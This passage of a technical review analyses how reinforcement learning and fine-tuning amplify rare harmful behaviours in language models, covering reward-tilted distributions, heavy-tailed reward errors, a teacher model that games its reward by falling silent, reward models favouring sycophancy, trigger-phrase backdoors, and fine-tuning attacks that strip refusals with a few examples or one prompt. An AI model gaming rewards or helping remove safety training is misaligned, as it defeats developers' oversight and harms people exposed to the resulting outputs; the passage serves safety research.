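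| The same request, most harmful rewording | Phi-4 | 19% | 1.7 | Already above |
| Harmful advice about a marriage | Llama-3.2-1B, after training with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.036 |
| Hateful phrase without its trigger | Backdoored model | 1 in 5,000 | 8.5 | 0.029 |

The divergence needed to amplify a behavior depends on the logarithm of its base rate, so errors in the base rate matter less than their size suggests. An estimate that is off by a factor of 50, the average error of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, changes the divergence needed to make the behavior certain by 3.9 nats and the divergence needed to raise its probability to 1 percent by only about 0.04 nats.

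The wording of a request can matter as much as the rarity of the behavior. For Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing the first request lowers the divergence needed to make the behavior certain by 9.2 nats, which is close to the smaller budget that Cohen and colleagues gave their conversational teacher. Every behavior in the table could reach a probability of 1 percent with a divergence of 0.20 nats or less.

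## What leads training to spend its budget on a harmful behavior

A divergence of 0.20 nats could raise the rate of any behavior in the last table to 1 percent, but a training run may use it for other changes. In reinforcement learning, a harmful behavior becomes more common only if the reward favors it and the model produces it often enough during training for the reward to take effect.

### The best model under a KL penalty

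For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $Q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where $P$ is the reference model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. To find the best $Q$, define a distribution that multiplies each reply's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

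Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms with $P(y)$ cancel and leave

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $Q$, and the second is never positive, so the best choice is $Q = P^*$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this short proof and calls $P^*$ the reward-tilted distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work on control theory in the 2000s, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

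Adding up $P^*$ over the replies in $H$ and over the rest gives the new odds of the behavior:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_H}{m_{\bar H}}$$

Here $m_H$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's harmful replies, and $m_{\bar H}$ is the same average over its harmless ones. If every harmful reply gets a reward $\Delta$ higher than every harmless one, the odds of a harmful reply grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Dymetman's formula for a reward of 1 or 0 is the case $\Delta = 1$.

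Suppose the base rate is one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.05.

| Reward advantage of harmful replies | Factor by which the odds grow | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.3 | 400 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.69 | 1 million | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8.9 million | 90% |
| 1.0 | 485 million | 99.8% |

At a reward advantage of 0.69, the behavior makes up half of all replies. The average reward has risen by 0.35, slightly more than the 0.31 penalty for a divergence of 6.2 nats. At an advantage of 0.3, the behavior is still so rare that a test of 1,000 replies would usually miss it. A developer who tracked the behavior's rate as the advantage drifted upward would see almost no change for a long time, and then see the rate rise quickly.

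The advantage a behavior needs grows slowly as the behavior gets rarer. At this value of $\beta$, each further factor of ten in rarity adds 0.115, so a one-in-a-billion behavior reaches 50 percent probability at an advantage of 1.04.

Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters in these formulas, so halving all the rewards has the same effect on the best model as doubling the penalty. In practice, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score from the reward model but made the replies win more often in comparisons, and that lowering the ceiling on the reward had much the same effect. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by $R$, the odds of a behavior can grow by at most a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, but with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ this limit is the factor of 485 million in the table.

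Many current training recipes have no KL penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, argue that the tilted distribution is still a reasonable model of these recipes, because training starts at the reference model and usually stops well before it converges. This is an approximation, because stopping early keeps the model close to its starting point but doesn't necessarily produce the nearby model that the formula describes.

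### Which behaviors the reward amplifies

The factor $m_H/m_{\bar H}$ depends on how the reward treats harmful and harmless replies. Shapira and colleagues, whose result for best-of-n sampling appeared earlier, prove a matching one for training with a KL penalty. The new rate is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ counted only over harmful replies, divided by $Z$, which is the average over all replies. Subtracting the base rate gives a covariance:

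$$q - p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P\big(\mathbf{1}_H,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_H - m_{\bar H}\big)}{Z}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_H$ is 1 for replies in $H$ and 0 for the rest. The behavior becomes more common exactly when $m_H$ is larger than $m_{\bar H}$. If the penalty is strong enough that $r/\beta$ is small for every reply, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is about $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the difference in average reward.

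When the reference model nearly always answers the same way, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that this nearly eliminates the amplification. Their conclusion holds under a strong penalty but can fail under a weak one. With $\beta = 1$, a reward advantage of 0.69 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to only two in a million. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same advantage makes $m_H$ a million times larger than $m_{\bar H}$, which offsets the behavior's rarity and raises its probability to 50 percent. The approximation for strong penalties gives about 15 in a million.

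Because $m_H$ averages exponentials, a small minority of harmful replies can dominate it. With the same base rate and penalty, suppose 999 out of 1,000 harmful replies score 0.1 below the harmless ones, while the remaining one scores 1.0 above them. The best model then shows the behavior 33 percent of the time, nearly always in its one high-scoring form, even though harmful replies score worse on average. A developer who checked only that average would have expected the rate to fall.

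Shapira and colleagues measured how often a learned reward favors sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and sampled 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. As the theory predicts, best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts as $n$ grew, and less sycophantic on the others.

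They attribute the gap to the people who compare replies for the reward model's training data. These raters may prefer a supportive answer or share the user's mistake. The experiment is good evidence about the direction of the change but weaker evidence about its size. Agreeing with users is already common, and the model was instructed to agree or correct, which may have produced replies it would seldom write on its own.

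A KL penalty does not narrow the gap between the training reward and the intended one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because training still maximizes the mistaken reward, only over a smaller set of models.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

The calculation so far assumes that $Z$ is finite. If the reward has no upper limit and extreme values are not rare enough, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. There is then no best model, because training can always improve the objective by shifting a little more probability to replies with even higher scores.

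Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out the consequences in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They use the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every $s > 0$, $e^{-sx}$ becomes negligible next to that chance as $x$ grows.

Their first theorem concerns a reference model whose rewards have this property. For any target $M$, however high, and any budget $\varepsilon$, however small, some other distribution has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\varepsilon$.

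The proof builds that distribution by choosing a very high threshold $t$ and raising the chance of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, whatever the threshold, while the divergence falls toward zero as $t$ grows. For example, suppose a share $1/t^3$ of the reference model's replies score above $t$, which gives an average reward of 1.5, and let $c = 10$.

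| Threshold | Base rate of higher rewards | New rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 1 in $10^{27}$ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row. With $c = 1{,}000$ it would rise by about 1,500, and the divergence would still approach zero as the threshold increased.

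Light tails prevent this. If the share of replies above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same construction would need about 10 nats at every high threshold, because the negative logarithm of that share would grow as fast as the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, with light tails, a limit on KL also limits the average reward.

The paper then models measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error makes measured reward heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high measured reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference model, yet have no better true quality than it does. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If true quality and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing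 the divergence penalty raises true quality without limit.

In the second row, the extreme replies are $10^{13}$ times as common but still make up only one reply in 100,000. Nearly everything else the model writes matches the reference. Whether the increase matters depends on what the extreme replies do.

Developers who log every reward would probably notice replies with extreme rewards. To learn such replies by reinforcement learning, a model normally has to write some of them during training. At a rate of one in 100,000, a million sampled replies would contain about ten, each with a reward in the millions, and the simplest check for outliers would find them. The check would be less reliable against a future model that works out how its reward is calculated and produces an extreme reply for the first time after training, though this scenario is more speculative. An outlier check would also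 miss modest errors, such as a reward advantage of 0.69 on a reply that should have scored lower.

Scores from current reward models don't seem to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 replies generated by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling would score too highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that generating it 1 percent of the time would take 13.35 nats of divergence, and this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

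The theorem also does not predict that training will end up at one of these strange models. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case true quality may improve too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Once the reward from rare, overrated replies is large, training that has used up the budget can still raise reward by making those replies more extreme, and it can free the divergence this requires by letting ordinary quality slip.

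A bounded reward, such as a test score of 1 or 0, rules out the unlimited case. Changing the divergence can also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence, a family that includes a close relative of chi-squared, keeps the reward finite for some heavy-tailed rewards where a limit on KL does not.

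### Why a careful imitator leaves room for strange behavior

When rewards are heavy-tailed, extreme replies can receive rewards high enough to justify the divergence needed to make them more likely. Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a bounded reward by considering what an imitator must treat as possible.

A fine-tuned model can stay close to a pretrained model without staying close to the people the pretrained model imitates. Pretraining reduces the divergence from the people who wrote the training text to the model, which hardly penalizes the model for giving small probabilities to things people never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the pretrained model gives it a probability of one in a million. This adds about 0.000001 nats to the divergence from the people to the model. A fine-tuned model that always takes the action is only 13.8 nats from the pretrained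 model, but infinitely far from the people.

Cohen and colleagues examine whether this problem persists with an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict the data badly then lose weight. No real computer can run this procedure, but it is a standard model of careful and open-minded prediction.

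Let $\xi$ be this imitator, $U$ a goal with values between 0 and 1, and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time. The notation $K(\cdot)$ stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Their Theorem 1, the existence theorem mentioned earlier, states that for any value $v$ below the best achievable one, as $\xi$ predicts it, there is a policy $\pi$ that achieves more than $v$ and whose divergence over all its future actions is small. The proof gives

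$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big) + d$$

in nats, which is slightly tighter than the printed theorem, where $\Delta$ is divided by $\ln 2$. The constant $d$ covers some fixed code for searching and planning. The third term describes a number that the search needs in order to know when to stop: $v$ times the probability of the history $x$ so far. Since $v$ is a free choice, one can often pick it to make this number simple.

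A policy that pursues the goal almost perfectly needs no more bits than it takes to describe the goal, the new event and the stopping point. The bound does not depend on how the people behaved.

The proof takes any program that predicts the people and adds an instruction to behave as before until $E$ happens and then pursue $U$. The instruction takes at most $\Delta$ bits, so the altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so data seen before then doesn't change their relative weights. Since this holds for every program, the altered programs together hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight when $E$ happens. The imitator then gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the goal-seeking policy gives it. The log of the policy's probability over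 the imitator's is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$ for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL.

This is the usual divergence $\ln(1/p)$, with $2^{-\Delta}$ replacing the base rate $p$. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the imitator would in effect assign the strange policy a probability of at least about one in a billion, and adopting the policy would take at most 20.8 nats.

More training data helps surprisingly little. Its only benefit is that more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Imitating uses no divergence, so the agent can keep its whole budget until such an event happens.

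It is less clear how small the bound is in practice. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small, but 100 characters of ordinary code come to 800 bits, or 555 nats, far above the budgets in their experiment. The theorem is most worrying for agents that run for a long time under a per-token limit. At 0.02 nats per token, such an agent would accumulate a budget of 555 nats in about 28,000 tokens.

### The teacher that fell silent

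The Mixtral experiment described in the opening section tests whether a real pretrained model leaves similar room. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. An empty line from the student scored 0.5 out of 1. Empty exchanges use very few of an episode's 256 tokens, so a silent teacher could collect many more rewards than a talkative one.

Cohen and colleagues gradually raised the budget for the whole episode from zero to 10 or 20 nats. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use. The teachers used much of it on the first few replies, to start the pattern of silence. Continuing the pattern then used little of the budget, because Mixtral already gives a high probability to more empty lines once a conversation is full of them. Twenty nats, but not 10, were enough for the teacher to also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more rewards.

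GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85 percent of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent, and it preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82 percent. It rated the 20-nat teacher more complex or unpredictable than the original in only 4 percent of comparisons.

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget halves the average divergence per token, but this did not bring the teacher closer to normal. Silence stayed about equally frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. A longer conversation leaves more text after the switch.

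These results support part of the argument. With a real imitator, training did arrive at a simple, unhelpful behavior that earned a high reward within the budget. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether pursuing a goal well makes a policy simple, and silence is simple regardless of its reward. The experiment also included no unprecedented event or dangerous behavior, and Mixtral only loosely resembles the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues don't report how often Mixtral itself stays silent, so the amount of amplification is unknown.

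### Training must find the behavior first

The tilted distribution and both theorems show that such models exist, but reinforcement learning has to find them by sampling. It would never sample the extreme replies in the heavy-tail example, which have base rates like one in $10^{18}$.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this matters. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, which let them set the base rate of an action exactly. In each game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit, and two tools lie beside it. The usual tool, a key, works 80 percent of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only the other tool, say a hammer, opens it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work.

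The researchers varied how often this switch appeared in the training games, then trained the models with GRPO and no KL penalty, rewarding them for escaping. Of the runs with small groups, 9 of 10 learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one in 232 or less often. Training even cut the rare action's probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards, which raised its probability and lowered the hammer's.

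Under GRPO, a group of attempts at the same problem teaches the model nothing if all of them fail. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore counted the groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. If a single attempt at problem $i$ does so with probability $s_i$, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

$$\sum_i \big(1-(1-s_i)^N\big)$$

with one term for every group in the run. They could calculate this number from the starting model before any reinforcement learning, and it predicted which of 400 runs would learn the switch. About 35 expected successful groups gave even odds, 10 gave a chance of one in ten, and 80 gave nine in ten.

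The count explains some otherwise puzzling results. With the same 102,400 attempts, only 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256 succeeded, because a second winner in the same group adds little. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised this to 10 of 10. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned, against a prediction of 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer still, the count implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it.

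A KL penalty made the search somewhat harder, but even a very strong one, with a coefficient of 1, raised the number of successful groups needed by only about 50%.

The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe, but the dependence on successes is probably more general. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in larger models, which they rewarded for producing a particular movie quote (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*).

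| Model | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 in 10,000 | 0 in 10,000 |

The models differ in more than their starting rates, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Still, a behavior that never appeared in 10,000 samples never became established.

Partial credit can produce much larger increases. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for text that merely resembled the quote, the quote's rate rose to nearly 50 percent instead of 10 percent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved one competition math problem 4 percent of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised that rate to 10 percent, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92 percent.

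Rewarding each step separately can make a behavior that consists of several uncommon choices much easier to find. In the earlier example of three choices with a probability of 1 percent each, a reward for only the complete behavior gives the model nothing to learn from until all three occur together, which happens once in a million replies. If each choice is rewarded by itself, the first occurs once in 100 replies, and once the model has learned it, the second also occurs once in 100. This is probably why silence was easy to find in the Mixtral experiment, where a single empty exchange already earned half a point.

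Clay and colleagues conclude that partial credit can teach behaviors with negligible support in the starting model, but their evidence is weaker for such rare behaviors. In the successful cases, the behavior started at about 0.5 and 4 percent. After they trained the math model to avoid the correct answer, partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, but the model still never solved the problem.

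### Two prices for rarity

Rarity therefore makes a behavior harder to amplify in two very different ways. The table compares the divergence needed to reach 50 percent with the number of replies a model would have to write to get 35 successes, if the figure from the puzzle game carried over and successes almost never shared a group.

| Base rate | Nats to reach 50% | Replies for 35 successes |
|---|---|---|
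| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 35,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 35 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 35 billion |

The divergence needed to make a rare behavior common grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of samples needed to find it grows in direct proportion to its rarity. The OLMo-2-7B run without a penalty sampled about a million replies, so it would have produced a one-in-a-million behavior about once, even if the behavior could have occurred on every prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, the need to find the behavior by sampling therefore gives much more protection than the KL budget. This protection is weaker when the reward gives partial credit, when the run is longer, or when a prompt's wording makes the behavior common.

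Supervised fine-tuning avoids the search, because its examples already contain the behavior. A toy model with two possible replies shows how large the difference is. Let a single adjustable number $z$ set the log odds of the harmful reply. The slope of the expected reward, when only the harmful reply earns a point, is

$$\frac{dq}{dz} = q(1-q)$$

which is about one in a million at the start. In supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, training raises $\ln q$ instead, and its slope is

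$$\frac{d \ln q}{dz} = 1-q$$

which is almost exactly 1. Following the first slope with small steps takes on the order of a million units of training to reach 50 percent. Following the second takes about 15. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers and many possible replies, so only the contrast carries over: a reward has little pull on a behavior the model hardly ever shows, while an example pulls at full strength however rare the behavior is.

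Clay and colleagues saw this contrast with Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning alone left the rate of the movie quote at zero. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset in which one in five examples contained the quote raised the rate to 42.8 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100 percent.

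## How a few training examples remove refusals

A fine-tuning attack trains an aligned model further until it complies with harmful requests. In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. GPT-4 then scored the harmfulness of the model's replies to 330 other harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the share of replies with the highest score from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

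Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat also lost most of its refusals. Training on ten examples raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 0.3 to 50 percent in only five weight updates, and training on 100 examples raised it to 80 percent. Qi and colleagues estimate that developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make such models safe.

### Attacks on newer models

Providers now often screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning attacks still worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Besides ordinary harmful examples, they tried jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak prompt that the attacker then uses on the finished model.

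Scores for replies to the StrongREJECT requests ranged from 0 for a useless reply to 1 for a maximally useful one. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more on models from all three companies, while several strong jailbreak prompts used without fine-tuning stayed below 0.6. Some newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. As few as ten harmful examples could remove nearly all refusals from two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

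Murphy and colleagues don't know why adding a jailbreak makes the training so much more effective. A jailbreak that partly works on its own may contribute by raising the base rate of compliance. Reaching 90 percent compliance takes at least 1.8 nats from a base rate of 10 percent, compared with 5.9 nats from 0.1 percent. In their data, jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning. But higher base rates can't be the whole explanation, because innocuous cues that don't work as jailbreaks sometimes made the training more effective too.

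The scores measure how willing and specific the replies are, not whether the instructions would work. Three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well on a general knowledge test after jailbreak-tuning as before, so the attack did not obviously make them less capable.

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced the training set to a single, fairly mild harmful request with no example answer. They used GRPO, so the model wrote its own replies, and a judge model gave higher rewards to those that complied in more detail. They tested the method on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In one broad test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13 percent of harmful requests before the training and 93 percent afterwards, with at least 60 percent compliance in each of the test's 44 categories of harm. Tests of ordinary abilities showed little change.

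This result is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning can't amplify a behavior it never samples, because the model probably produced some replies worth rewarding from the start. GPT-OSS-20B already complied with two of the ten test requests in the same category as the training prompt, and the reward gave partial credit. On three other tests, it complied with almost no requests before training, and its compliance rate rose above 90 percent afterward. Training on a request where compliance was fairly common therefore also removed refusals where compliance had been very rare.

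The objective also penalized KL divergence from the aligned model, but only on the single training prompt. Such a penalty is weak even there. With a coefficient of 0.05, raising compliance from 20 to 95 percent incurs a penalty of at least 0.07, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The main finding from 2023 has therefore held up on later models, although screening has made it harder to attack models through a provider's service. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models of late 2026, because these experiments used smaller open-weight models and commercial models from 2025 or earlier.

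### Why the first few tokens matter most

Five updates can undo much of a model's safety training partly because that training changes only a small part of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained and aligned versions of the same models. On 330 harmful requests, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests.

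The researchers then started the pretrained model's reply with a refusal phrase and let the model continue. Harmful replies fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. With the pretrained Gemma-7B, they fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. Neither model had received any safety training. The models had learned from their training corpora that more refusal usually follows a refusal.

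Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin. To check whether this happens in practice, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

They trace this pattern to how developers do safety training. The example replies that people write rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward cannot discourage what would follow one.

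Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 70 percent to 0.01 percent but doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens that follow that opening. Harmful replies with this opening become 7,000 times less likely, but anything that restores the opening brings them back in full. The aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved somewhat like this. When its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42 percent of the time, and with the first 40 tokens, 57 percent of the time.

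A fine-tuning attack changes the same few tokens back. A compliant opening token with a probability of 1.5 percent has a training loss of 4.2 nats, while a later token with a probability of 80 percent has a loss of 0.22 nats. The gradient with respect to the token's own logit has magnitude 0.985 for the opening token and 0.2 for the later one, so training pushes the opening token's logit up more strongly.

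When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the resulting KL divergence from the aligned model were all largest at the first few tokens of the response. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions at these tokens prevented most of the damage to its refusals, which supports the view that fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing how responses begin.

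### The divergence an attack needs

The same experiment measured the share of harmful replies after every two gradient steps. If we treat these shares as sampling probabilities, the two-outcome formula gives the smallest KL divergence from the aligned model that could produce each share.

| Gradient steps | Harmful replies | Log odds of a harmful reply | Minimum KL per reply (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
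| 0 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.4% | −1.2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 2.0 | 3.3 |

For the last row, the calculation is

$$0.879 \ln\frac{0.879}{0.015} + 0.121 \ln\frac{0.121}{0.985} \approx 3.58 - 0.25 = 3.3 \text{ nats}$$

The log odds rise by 2.9 over the first two steps, 2.4 over the next two and 0.8 over the last two. This agrees with the two-reply model of supervised fine-tuning in the previous section, where a harmful example has less effect as harmful replies become more common.

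The actual divergence was probably higher than 3.3 nats, because fine-tuning on 100 examples also changes the wording, length and content of the replies.

The true minimum divergence may be higher than the one in the table, because the 1.5 percent is an average over 330 requests whose base rates may differ greatly. If the aligned model always answered five of them harmfully and answered each of the others harmfully one time in 10,000, the average would still be 1.5 percent, but raising it to 87.9 percent would take an average of at least 7.6 nats per reply, more than twice the minimum in the table. Differences between requests can never lower the minimum, because the average of the separate divergences is always at least as large as the divergence between the average rates.

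Even the minimum is valid only if the shares are sampling probabilities. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A reply can then switch from refusal to compliance when the probability of a compliant opening moves from 49 to 51 percent, a divergence of only 0.0008 nats. The rise from 1.8 to 88.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore can't be converted into nats. In the later paper, repeated tests of the same model gave slightly different rates, which suggests random sampling. But if the settings favored likely tokens, the underlying probabilities may have changed by less than assumed in the table.

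Qi and colleagues plot the KL from the aligned model at each token but don't report a total per reply, so the 3.3 nats can't be compared directly with a measurement. A rough comparison uses forward KL instead. Moving from 1.5 to 87.9 percent requires at least 2.0 nats, and Chen and colleagues measured values of 3.0 and above for supervised fine-tuning on harmless tasks. Those values come from other models and were measured on the training task, but they suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can move a model as far on that task as an attack needs to move it on harmful requests.

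The minimum divergence also depends on the reference model. The pretrained Llama-2-7B already gave harmful replies 68.6 percent of the time, so raising the rate to 87.9 percent takes a minimum of only 0.10 nats by the same formula. Reducing the rate from 68.6 to 1.5 percent takes at least 1.1 nats. A limit on divergence from the pretrained model would therefore do almost nothing to stop an attack like this one, and could restrict safety training more than the attack.

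The measured divergence also depends on which requests a developer uses to measure it. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model gave harmful replies to 7.6 percent of requests without the trigger and 90.9 percent with it. These rates imply a KL divergence from the aligned model of at least 0.06 nats without the trigger and at least 3.4 nats with it.

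### When harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 after fine-tuning models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of harmful replies from 5.5 to 31.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent in Llama-2-7b-Chat. The increases with Dolly were somewhat smaller.

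In the broadest recent test, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight aligned chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, for a total of 138 runs (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). In 84 runs, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The kind of training data made a large difference. In the main set of experiments, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a dataset of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Math word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 percentage points after training on math. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. In the runs where instruction data weakened its refusals,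 it complied with 34 to 59 percent after training with small adapters and up to 84 percent after training all the weights.

Changing only the random seed also shifted results by up to 26 points, so one safe result doesn't show that a dataset is harmless for a given model.

Two studies selected the most damaging examples from these datasets. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked examples by how strongly each would push the model's internal activations toward compliance. They then fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples from Dolly, chosen at random or from either end of the ranking. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply.

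| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 riskiest | 1,000 safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.9% | 9.7% | 91.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 5.2% | 65.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 9.3% | 83.0% | 8.3% |

The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. Fine-tuning on them changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens of its replies.

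A small random sample can make a dataset look safer to train on than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on 1,000 random examples from Dolly slightly lowered the rate on this test, but training on 10,000 raised it to 59.7 percent.

Some of the riskiest examples may not have been entirely harmless. When Zhang and colleagues instead picked the 1,000 Dolly examples that a safety classifier rated most likely to be unsafe, Llama-3-8B's rate still rose to 71.4 percent. With Alpaca, the examples picked by the classifier gave a rate of only 20 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for those ranked riskiest by the researchers' own method.

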